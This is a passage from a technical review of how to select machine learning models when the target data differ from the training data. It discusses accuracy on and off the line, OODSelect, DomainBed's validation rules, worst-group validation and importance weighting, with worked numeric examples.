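Among ordinary ERM models built on the same network, longer training usually raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but the effect was small. On one of the two unfamiliar hospitals, these models' ID and OOD accuracies each varied by only about two points, so stopping at the best validation score would have sacrificed little OOD accuracy. The starting network mattered far more, since OOD accuracy could differ by about 20 points between networks with similar ID accuracy.

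The trend was much clearer across the 24,000 diverse models. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The best models for the new hospital therefore had middling validation scores, and selecting by in-domain validation accuracy would have missed them.

This trade-off is a property of the pool of models, not of the task. Other researchers have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiment by building knowledge of the task into their models. To get diverse models, Teney and colleagues trained only new last layers on frozen features, because training whole networks this way took too much compute. The experiment therefore leaves open how strongly fully trained networks would show the same curve.

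### Did earlier studies sample too few kinds of model?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed negative correlations because they looked at too narrow a set of models. Researchers usually vary the architecture, but different architectures can learn much the same features and fail in similar ways. Plotting only fully trained models leaves out what happens during training. Pooling networks with different overall performance can also hide a trend that exists within each network.

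They tested this on their own data by keeping only the ERM models trained for all ten passes and putting all ten starting networks on one plot. The falling trends vanished, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

In-domain validation can hide the problem in the same way, because tuning every method for maximum ID accuracy before comparing OOD results discards the models that could have revealed a trade-off. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning all their methods to 98–99% ID accuracy. A correlation would be hard to detect over such a narrow range.

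Narrow sampling seems to explain missed trade-offs on datasets like Camelyon17 better than it explains the close fits on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues followed a network through all 350 training passes on CIFAR-10, and its accuracies moved along the line. On Camelyon17, they found that much of the scatter arose late in training, which agrees with Teney and colleagues' result.

Reviewers objected that nobody had claimed the positive correlation always holds. In their supplement, Teney and colleagues agree that the experiments showed only a frequent pattern, but reply that later work treated it as an assumption that needed no checking. They aim to prove that exceptions exist and say their frequency is difficult to estimate.

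A practitioner's pool can also be too narrow. It may lack a model with slightly lower validation accuracy that would have done much better on the target, and selection regret does not include that loss. Saving early checkpoints is an easy way to widen the pool.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets, without the diversity penalty. They trained standard models with ERM and common variants, such as balancing the classes or mixing pairs of training examples. They used ten seeds per method and recorded the scores after every pass through the training data. Three of the datasets come from Wild-Time, a collection whose target data come from a different period than the training data.

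| Task | What differs in the target | OOD measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign preprint abstracts to 172 subjects | Time period | Accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds: classify birds into two types | Link between bird and background reversed | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Focus on the worst combination of topic and label | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after fine-tuning, very little with frozen features |
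| Yearbook portraits: classify as male or female | Time period | Average and worst-period accuracy | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Predict hospital readmission | Time period | AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases | Mostly rising |

The researchers count the first four as cases of inverse correlation, "to different extents", but the evidence is uneven. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were deliberately reversed, so a trade-off there is no surprise. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the comparison also switches from accuracy on typical data to accuracy on the worst group. The preprint abstracts provide the strongest evidence of the four, because the shift is natural and the measure is ordinary accuracy. Even there, part of the trade-off between methods could come from changing subject frequencies. A method that adjusts for those frequencies can lose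 accuracy on the old mix of subjects and gain it on the new one without using different features.

The yearbook result matters because the small trade-off appeared at the top right of the plot, where selectors usually find their candidates. A rising trend across the whole pool would reassure most selectors, but it can hide this trade-off.

### A linear example

A single spurious feature is enough to produce a trade-off. Teney and colleagues show this with linear regression, where the model predicts a number y. An invariant feature helps determine y in the same way in every domain. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of y, and the amount of noise, α, depends on the domain:

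y = γ × x_inv + ε_inv

x_spu = y + α × ε_spu

Here ε_inv and ε_spu are independent random noise. The researchers prove that adding such a feature to the regression lowers the ID loss, and that it raises the OOD loss if α changes enough between training and target.

The smallest case has one feature of each kind. Let γ be 1, let both noise terms have variance 1, and let α² be 0.25 in training and 4 on the target. A model that gives weight w to the spurious feature and 1 − w to the invariant one makes an error of (1 − w)ε_inv − wαε_spu. Its mean squared error is therefore

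(1 − w)² + w²α²

| Weight on the spurious feature | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Training produces w = 0.8, which has the lowest possible ID loss, but the best model for the target has w = 0.2. Both losses fall as w increases to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the ID loss continues to fall while the OOD loss rises. On a scatter plot, these models would show the same rise and fall as the diverse models on Camelyon17.

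In this example, the spurious feature becomes noisier on the target, but its correlation does not reverse, and a small weight on it still helps. ERM gives it too much weight because it chooses the weight that suits the noise level in the training data. The model with w = 0.8 becomes worse than one that ignores the spurious feature once α² on the target exceeds 1.5, six times its training value. If the noise fell instead, the same model would do better on the target than in training.

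### Label noise and nuisance features

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied models that fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use details of the input that are irrelevant to the task, which the researchers call nuisance features. This may do little harm on ordinary held-out data, but it can do a lot if those features change in the target data.

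In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to zero training error on versions of Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels. The target data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

They then used FMoW satellite images, arranged so that geographic region was correlated with the label in training, and fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks. The results depended on both the noise and how closely the models fitted it:

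- With clean labels, models that fitted the training data perfectly showed a rising trend.
- With label noise at a probability of 0.5, models that fitted the training data perfectly showed a falling trend.
- With the same noise, models that did not fit it perfectly, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower layers, still showed a rising trend, though a weaker one.

In these experiments, the trend did not reverse without spurious correlation, but spurious correlation alone was not enough to reverse it. A noise level of 0.5 is far higher than most curated datasets would have.

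**Why small weights add up.** Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this result for a linear classifier that predicts the positive class when its score is above zero. The true label depends only on signal features, and the shift changes only nuisance features. Suppose the classifier uses m nuisance features. The proof needs three conditions:

- The weight on each of these features has a size between τ and M.
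- On average, the shift lowers the score by at least γ for each unit of total nuisance weight.
- The highest positive score, C, is no more than τγm, so the average shift is large enough to cancel it.

If σ bounds the random variation of the shift in each feature, an input that had a positive score loses it with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, let every nuisance weight be 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. If the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, the bound guarantees that at least 22% of these shifts will change its prediction. With 100 features, the guarantee rises to at least 99%, because the shift acts on twice as many weights.

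The second condition is demanding because it requires the shift to work against the learned weights, whereas Miller and colleagues' proof of a linear trend assumes that the shift and the weights are unrelated. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact independence is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough. A slight misalignment is enough if the amount per feature stays the same as m grows. If the shift had random directions, its effects on different features would partly cancel, and the bound would no longer approach certainty. A fixed shift that lowers every score also helps with inputs in the negative class, so the total damage depends on the mix of classes.

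At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulation, adding noisy data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. More data does not always have this effect. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), an ERM network on a different version of Colored MNIST trailed a network that saw only grey images by 13 points with 500 training examples, but only 3 with 2,000.

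Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also find in theory that label noise makes reliance on spurious features worse, but they conjecture that this failure is less pronounced in practice. A selector can check for the risky combination of noisy labels and perfect fit without target data, by auditing a sample of training labels and looking at the candidates' training accuracy. If every candidate fits noisy labels perfectly, it is worth adding some models that stopped training earlier.

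### Can a benchmark with a line test for spurious features?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a benchmark can expose reliance on a spurious feature only if that reliance lowers accuracy on the target. According to an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the feature's correlation with the label must reverse on the target or become weak enough relative to the noise. When this condition holds, models that rely on the feature gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy, which breaks the strong positive correlation between the two. A benchmark with a clear rising line therefore does not meet the condition. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified, whereas Teney and colleagues apply the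 term to the training objective.

In the digit example, the boundary is the shape model's accuracy of 75%. Suppose colour matches the label on 80% of target images, down from 85% in training. The correlation has weakened, but a model that uses colour would still score higher than the shape model on a benchmark built on this target.

The researchers audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and most of them showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs to illustrate what such benchmarks can miss. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If the test hospital's X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, the model's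 accuracy will still look good.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks that lack a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They also recommend that researchers stop averaging results over datasets that behave differently, and suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a feature and the label.

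Their argument has limits as a guide to selection. The lack of a linear trend does not prove that a benchmark is a good test of spurious features, because scatter can have other causes. Miller and colleagues removed the trend on CIFAR-10 just by building the test set from very few original images. Whether a trend appears also depends on the models. If the digit classifiers being compared all use shape, the trend would hold even with the colours reversed.

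The audit also does not establish how often harmful shifts occur in deployment. If most real targets resemble the benchmarks that show the correlation, in-domain validation will usually serve a practitioner well, even though those benchmarks cannot test for spurious features. Collecting benchmarks because they lack the correlation would make in-domain validation look unreliable, but that would also be an artifact of selection. Bell (2024) reports that the best training method often differs between benchmarks designed around spurious correlations, and advises relying on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

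On DomainBed, specialized training methods rarely beat ERM, which Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues see as a sign that the benchmarks lack harmful shifts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests instead that the shifts are subtle and spread over many features, so the specialized methods have difficulty finding them. In Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, by contrast, the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly. Subtle, spread-out shifts could explain why the specialized methods fail on DomainBed, but they do not by themselves explain why ID and OOD accuracy rise together.

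### OODSelect: searching for hidden reversals

A rising line over a whole test set can coexist with a falling one over part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts, and describe it in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data, and measure each model's accuracy on a held-out ID test set.
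2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every OOD example.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1. Each model then has a weighted OOD accuracy.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy as low as possible. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.
5. Take the selected examples and measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

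In symbols, step 4 minimizes

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. Gradient descent makes the search computationally feasible, but it may miss the best subset. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Full OOD set | Largest subset | Share | Models trained |
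|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. A change in class frequencies does not explain the reversal, because the share of images without a finding was 38% in the full set and 39% in the subset. The prevalence of one category of pleural condition, which affects the lining of the lungs, was 61% in the full set and 68%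 in the subset, which implies about 38% among the images left out.

On Terra Incognita, the correlation fell from 0.89 on all the images to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The search tended to leave out images like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, and to keep partly hidden animals and infrared shots. On PACS, where the target images are sketches, the correlation reversed only on small subsets, but the search could lower it from 0.81 to about zero while keeping 60% of the images.

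### Would any search find a reversal?

OODSelect searches for the lowest correlation it can find, so a negative result is not surprising in itself. On the X-rays, it could adjust 71,433 weights to suit at most 1,800 models, so it could easily have fit chance patterns in those particular models' errors.

The researchers guarded against this by splitting the models into separate groups for running the search, tuning it and testing the result. An accidental pattern should disappear on the test models, but the negative correlations remained. In a stricter version, they put whole architecture families in separate groups, for example by searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, gave similar results.

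Two simpler ways of choosing examples also failed to produce the effect. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so picking difficult images is not enough to reverse the correlation. The small effect on PACS is further evidence that the search cannot produce a large reversal on every dataset.

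These checks make it unlikely that the reversals are accidents of the search, but they do not establish that a distribution shift caused the reversals. All the models learned from the same training data and may share a shortcut. If that shortcut sometimes fails, the models that use it will do badly on the images where it fails, and such images exist even in data from the training distribution.

In the digit example, both models are right on 63.75% of images from the pooled training domains, only the colour model on 21.25%, only the shape model on 11.25% and neither on 3.75%. If we remove 12 of every 100 images, all from those that only the colour model gets right, the shape model scores 85% on the remaining 88 and the colour model 83%. The ranking has reversed on 88% of the data without any shift, and it would reverse for new shape and colour models too. A large subset on which the reversal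 persists for unseen models is therefore good evidence of a shared shortcut, but not of a harmful change between training and target. Running OODSelect on held-out ID data would help distinguish the two.

Wrong labels in the OOD set could also contribute. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true class 90% of the time matches the given label on only 10% of mislabelled images, while a model that predicts the true class 80% of the time matches it on 20%. Better models therefore score lower on these images, consistently across architectures. The comparison with the most misclassified examples does not fully rule this out, because that group mixes mislabelled images with correctly labelled but difficult ones.

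Descriptions of the subsets only partly help to decide between these explanations. The X-ray collection has medical and demographic records, and the selected patients differed from the rest in several respects. For the other image datasets, the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The results were inconsistent, and one description of the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions".

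One version of the abstract of *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. The published version uses "can be", which fits the evidence better.

A reversal within a subset does not change which model makes the fewest errors overall, so if a hospital's patients resemble the full X-ray set, the correlation of 0.86 is still a reason to choose models with high validation accuracy. If the hospital mainly treats patients like those in the subset, or if errors on them are especially harmful, choosing by the same validation scores leads to the wrong models.

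## Validating on other domains, worst groups and reweighted data

A hospital whose patients differ from the pooled training data needs a validation score that reflects its own patients. In-domain validation gives every held-out example equal weight, so the most common kinds of example dominate the score. Several other rules use nearly the same labelled data but split or weight it differently. The table shows the scores they give the colour and shape models, whose true accuracies on the target are 10% and 75%.

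| Rule | Colour model | Shape model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Accuracy minus feature variation | 75 | 75 | Tie |
| Worst class | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Worst group, by colour and label | 0% | 75% | Shape |
| Importance weighting | 74% | 53% | Colour |

Only worst-group validation picks the shape model outright, and it can do so only because someone suspected colour and recorded it.

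### DomainBed's three rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules in DomainBed, each with its own assumption about the target:

- In-domain validation, as before, assumes that the target resembles the training data. In DomainBed it uses a fifth of each training domain.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training domain, each time leaving that domain out and testing on it. The hyperparameters with the best average score then serve to train a final model on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and the target are all draws from one distribution over domains, and that the goal is good average performance under it.
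- Oracle selection uses target labels, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one look at the target per hyperparameter setting and no early stopping.

The July 2020 version of their paper reports on 45,900 networks, covering nine training algorithms and seven datasets. For each algorithm and each target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. The table gives ERM's average target accuracy with and without Colored MNIST.

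| Rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation does 3.2 points worse on average than in-domain validation, but about four fifths of that gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the average gap is only 0.8 points. The gain from oracle selection is also uneven across datasets. When Colored MNIST is excluded, most of the remaining gain comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs.

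The published version covers more algorithms, fourteen by the count in *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021). ERM's results with in-domain validation barely changed. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces figures from DomainBed's later leaderboard. ERM's accuracy there is within one point of the 2020 value on the four datasets that appear in both sets of results.

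The construction of Colored MNIST may explain why leave-one-domain-out does so badly there. DomainBed makes each of the three domains the target in turn, so the domain with reversed colours is in the training data for two of the three targets. Suppose domain A is the target. A network trained on domain B alone learns to follow colour and scores 10% on the reversed domain. A network trained on the reversed domain alone learns the opposite colour rule and scores 20% on B. If some hyperparameter settings prevent a network from learning anything, that network scores 50% on both, so leave-one-domain-out selects those settings. The final model then scores about 50% on A, although a network that trains properly on both domains could reach 75% by using shape. The average over the three targets would be (50 + 50 + 10) / 3, or 37%, close to the measured 34.2%. In-domain validation would select networks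 that use shape for the first two targets and colour for the third, which gives an average of 53%, close to the measured 52.0%.

Leave-one-domain-out validation fails more simply in the usual version of the example, where the reversed domain is the target. The colour rule that a network learns on A scores 80% on B, and the one it learns on B scores 90% on A. Colour therefore averages 85%, against 75% for shape, and is selected. The real sample size here is the number of domains, so however many images A and B contain, these two scores are no evidence that there is a domain where the colour rule scores 10%.

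Both practical rules also missed networks in the hyperparameter search that did much better on the target. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for such data, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it scored 70.2% with oracle selection, but 51.8% with in-domain validation and 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out.

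### A separate validation domain

Koh and colleagues built a different protocol into WILDS. For Camelyon17, models are trained on data from three hospitals, compared on a fourth, and tested on a fifth. Unlike leave-one-domain-out, this protocol validates the same model that will be used, but the validation domain's data is left out of training.

The validation domain does not have to resemble the target closely. As with the benchmarks discussed earlier, the shape model scores higher as long as colour matches the label on fewer than 75% of the validation images, even though colour matches the label on 10% of the target images.

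*OoD-Bench* ties the choice of rule to the kind of shift. In diversity shift, the target contains features that are absent from the training data, such as a new drawing style. In correlation shift, the same features occur in both but relate differently to the label. Write p for the training distribution, q for the target distribution and z for a feature that does not determine the label. Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the values that occur in both. The sizes of the two shifts, each between 0 and 1, are

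diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

In the digit example, colour has zero diversity shift. Its correlation shift is 0.10 between the two training domains and 0.75 between the pooled training data and the target. Calculating the second shift requires target labels, so a practitioner can measure only the first, which badly understates the shift to the target.

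*OoD-Bench* used in-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, where diversity shift dominates, and a separate validation domain for Camelyon17 and for NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. For Colored MNIST and the portrait dataset CelebA, it selected models with target labels, because correlation shift can make in-domain validation misleading. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a practitioner without target labels cannot do it. Selecting with target labels also cannot find a model that relies on digit shape if no candidate does, and ERM still scored only 29.9% on Colored MNIST, against 60.2% for IRM.

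On Camelyon17, all sixteen algorithms in *OoD-Bench* scored between 91.2% and 95.5% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues had found far wider scatter there, so using a validation hospital may have screened out the bad models. That can't fully explain the difference, because Naganuma and colleagues also avoided the scatter with in-domain validation, though they tested on a different hospital.

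A model that passes a test in one outside domain may have passed only because that domain resembles the one it was trained on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models of recurrence risk on one centre and tested them on another. The less the two groups of patients resembled each other, the further the predicted risks were from the actual ones, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy.

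They turn this into a rule that a hospital choosing among published models should take the one whose original patients had an average outcome closest to that of its own patients. Models from closer cohorts predicted risk more accurately (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.74). The rule needs only the hospital's overall outcome rate, which its records may already contain. However, six cohorts yield at most 30 pairs, and these overlap. The rule also mainly addresses whether predicted risks are right on average, and a model can be right on average but still poor at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

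### Penalizing features that vary between domains

Average accuracy ignores a warning in the digit example, namely that colour's link to the label differs between the two training domains. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn that warning into a penalty. They define the variation of a feature φ by comparing its distribution across domains among examples with the same label:

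V(φ) = the largest value, over labels y and pairs of training domains e and e′, of TV(p(φ | y, e), p(φ | y, e′))

TV is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their rule averages V over all the features that a network's final classifier uses, and picks the model with the highest value of

validation accuracy − r₀ × average variation

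The constant r₀ sets how much accuracy to give up for stability. Its ideal value depends on how much more the features will vary on the target, which nobody knows in advance. Ye and colleagues therefore substitute the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation, both computed over candidates within 10 points of the best validation score.

The rule assumes that an informative feature which hardly varies across the training domains will hardly vary elsewhere. Under this assumption, the increase in worst-domain error on unseen domains provably shrinks to zero as the variation does. The assumption must be limited to informative features because, among about two million features from networks trained on OfficeHome, some uninformative ones were almost constant across the training domains but still changed a great deal on the target.

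They then trained 200 models for each of 12 targets and compared their rule with in-domain validation.

| Dataset | In-domain validation | With the variation penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 |
| OfficeHome | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 |

With the penalty, the selected model was more accurate on nine targets, less accurate on one and equally accurate on two. Two artistic domains, with gains of 3.5 and 3.9 points, account for more than half of the total improvement. Each comparison involves only one pool of models, so the smaller gains could easily be luck.

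In the digit example, the colour feature has a variation of 0.1, because colour matches the label on 90% of images in one domain and 80% in the other. The shape feature has a variation of 0. With r₀ = 1, both models score 75. They tie because the formula for r₀ always makes the penalty cancel the lead in accuracy when a pool has only two candidates and the more accurate one varies more. Any larger r₀ would pick shape. If colour had matched the label on 85% of images in both training domains, its variation would be 0 and the rule would pick colour for any r₀. Ye and colleagues describe an extreme case in which colour determines the label in every training domain and the relationship reverses everywhere else. It is then impossible to tell from the training data whether the task is to recognize digits or colours, so no rule based on that data can be reliable.

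### Domains that pretraining has already covered

When candidates start from a pretrained model, a domain missing from the fine-tuning data may still resemble the pretraining data. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They compared updating the whole network with updating only the last layer, which relies on the pretrained features. On OfficeHome, updating only the last layer gave higher accuracy on unseen domains, 67.9% against 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet photographs, it gave much lower accuracy, 45.9% against 77.1%. When pretraining used unlabelled images, it was also less accurate on OfficeHome, 43.4% against 57.3%.

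The ranking of ten training algorithms changed under that second kind of pretraining, and with two target domains at a time on the larger datasets. RSC rose from seventh place to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth, although only fractions of a point separate many of the algorithms. Practitioners benefit from pretraining that covers the target. Pretraining that covers the validation domain but not the target is a risk, because the validation score overstates how well models that kept most of their pretrained features will do on the target.

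In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined this with models like CLIP, which learn to match images with text. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar a model's representation of each image was to its representation of the correct class name. After the model was fine-tuned on other domains, its accuracy was close to zero on the images with the lowest similarity and close to perfect on those with the highest. They removed the lowest range, where many labels were wrong, and split the remaining images into a lower-similarity and a higher-similarity part. Every method they tested did poorly on the lower-similarity part. On the higher-similarity part, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain.

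Low similarity may partly reflect images that are hard for any model, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining. It still suggests that when the target is unusual, it is useful to compare candidates separately on the validation images with low similarity. The measure requires the correct label, so it cannot be used on unlabelled target data.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much oracle selection gained over in-domain validation in choosing hyperparameter settings. Across four groups of targets from DomainNet and NICO++, a larger dataset related to NICO, the average gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. This gain is the selection regret of in-domain validation. It is small, as one would expect from accuracy on the line for these shifts in drawing style and background.

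### Worst-group validation

If someone can name the suspected feature and record it, a more direct test is possible. Worst-group validation divides the validation data by that attribute and the label, computes accuracy in each group, and picks the model whose lowest group accuracy is highest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, set out the reasoning. Suppose the target consists of the same groups as the training data in unknown proportions β. Then

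target accuracy = Σ β_g × accuracy in group g

A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so worst-group accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for every possible mix.

The digit example has four groups, formed by two colours and two labels. In the pooled training domains, the two groups in which colour and label disagree contain 7.5% of the images each. The colour model is wrong on all of them, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape model is right on 75% of every group, so worst-group validation selects it. The target seems to involve a change in what colour means if only the images are available, but recording the groups shows that it is a different mix of the same four. A model's accuracy on any such mix is at least its worst-group accuracy. If the target has the same mix as the training data, however, choosing the shape model lowers accuracy by 10 points.

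Small groups make worst-group accuracy noisy. In CheXpert, one of the chest X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training images. A validation set of 22,280 images with the same proportions would contain about 67 from that group, and an accuracy of 80% on 67 images has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. When many candidate models are compared, the one with the highest score may have won by chance.

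Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 image, text and medical datasets. Algorithms designed to protect small groups helped only under some kinds of shift, and the successful ones relied on group labels for model selection. When group labels were missing, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class was "surprisingly effective", and this requires only the ordinary class labels.

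Worst-class accuracy can reveal a spurious feature that fails more often in one class than in another. Suppose colour agrees with the label on 95% of the images in a common class and 60% of those in a rare one. The colour model's overall accuracy may be above 90%, but its worst-class accuracy is 60%, so worst-class validation would pick a shape model that scores 75% in both classes. In the running example, colour fails equally often in both classes, so the colour model scores 85% on each and worst-class validation picks it.

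Group labels cannot be used to test a model on attributes that never occur in the training data. The labels may also record the wrong attribute. For instance, dividing the digits by pen-stroke thickness would not expose the colour model. Yu and colleagues add that when a method claims to need no group information, choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy is a kind of oracle selection. Even with the right groups, worst-group accuracy may not carry over from ID to OOD data, as the *DeconDTN-Toolkit* results showed.

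Yang and colleagues also report a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision of the class where it is lowest. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, one model might find 60 of them and raise 99 false alarms, while another finds 90 and raises 990. The second has the higher worst-class accuracy, 90% against 60%, but only 8% of its alarms are right, compared with 38% for the first. Which model is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is, which worst-group accuracy doesn't take into account.

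### Importance weighting

Worst-group validation covers every possible mix of groups. With unlabelled target data, a selector can try to estimate the actual mix. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2007, called importance-weighted cross-validation, which gives more weight to the kinds of validation examples that are common in the target data.

Write p_S for the distribution of the labelled source data and p_T for the target distribution. Let c(x, y) be 1 if the model is right on input x with label y, and 0 otherwise. Then

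target accuracy = Σ p_T(x, y) c(x, y) = Σ p_S(x, y) × [p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)] × c(x, y)

The second step multiplies and divides by p_S(x, y). It is valid only if everything that occurs on the target also occurs in the source data, a condition known as overlap. The ratio in brackets has two factors:

p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) = [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × [p_T(y | x) / p_S(y | x)]

If inputs relate to labels in the same way in both distributions, the second factor equals 1. The first factor, w(x), depends only on inputs, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. Target accuracy is then approximately the average of w(x) c(x, y) over the validation examples. A common way to estimate w is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of both, w(x) is the classifier's probability of "target" divided by its probability of "source".

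For example, suppose 80% of past patients at one clinic were young and 20% were old, while at a new clinic 30% are young and 70% are old. Young patients from the first clinic get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and old patients from that clinic get a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5.

| | Accuracy, young | Accuracy, old | Ordinary validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
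| Model 2 | 90% | 85% | 89.0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary validation picks model 1. If both conditions hold, the weighted scores are right, and picking model 2 avoids a regret of 9 points.

In the digit example the first condition holds and the second fails. Shape and colour indicate the same label on 67.5% of the pooled training images and on 30% of the target images, so those images get a weight of 0.30 / 0.675 = 0.44. The images on which they disagree get 0.70 / 0.325 = 2.15. Each model's estimate adds the weighted share of images that both models get right to the weighted share that only it gets right:

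colour: 0.44 × 63.75% + 2.15 × 21.25% ≈ 74%

shape: 0.44 × 63.75% + 2.15 × 11.25% ≈ 53%

The true values are 10% and 75%. Weighting widened the colour model's apparent lead from 10 points to 21. The target contains many more images on which the two models disagree, so weighting gives such images more influence. This is misleading because colour is usually right on them in the training data.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard diagnostic, but it would not reveal the problem here. It estimates how many equally weighted examples would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. In this case it is 61% of the actual number, which looks adequate. It can detect poor overlap, but it gives no information about labels.

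Knowing how the labels relate to colour in the target data would correct the estimate. If someone knew that colour matches the label on only 10% of target images, the correct weights would be 0.10 / 0.85 ≈ 0.12 for images where they match and 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 for the others. These weights give exactly 10% and 75%. Bertsimas and colleagues try to supply such knowledge during training by using average outcomes from a meta-analysis to approximate the second factor. This made the predicted risks more accurate in most settings.

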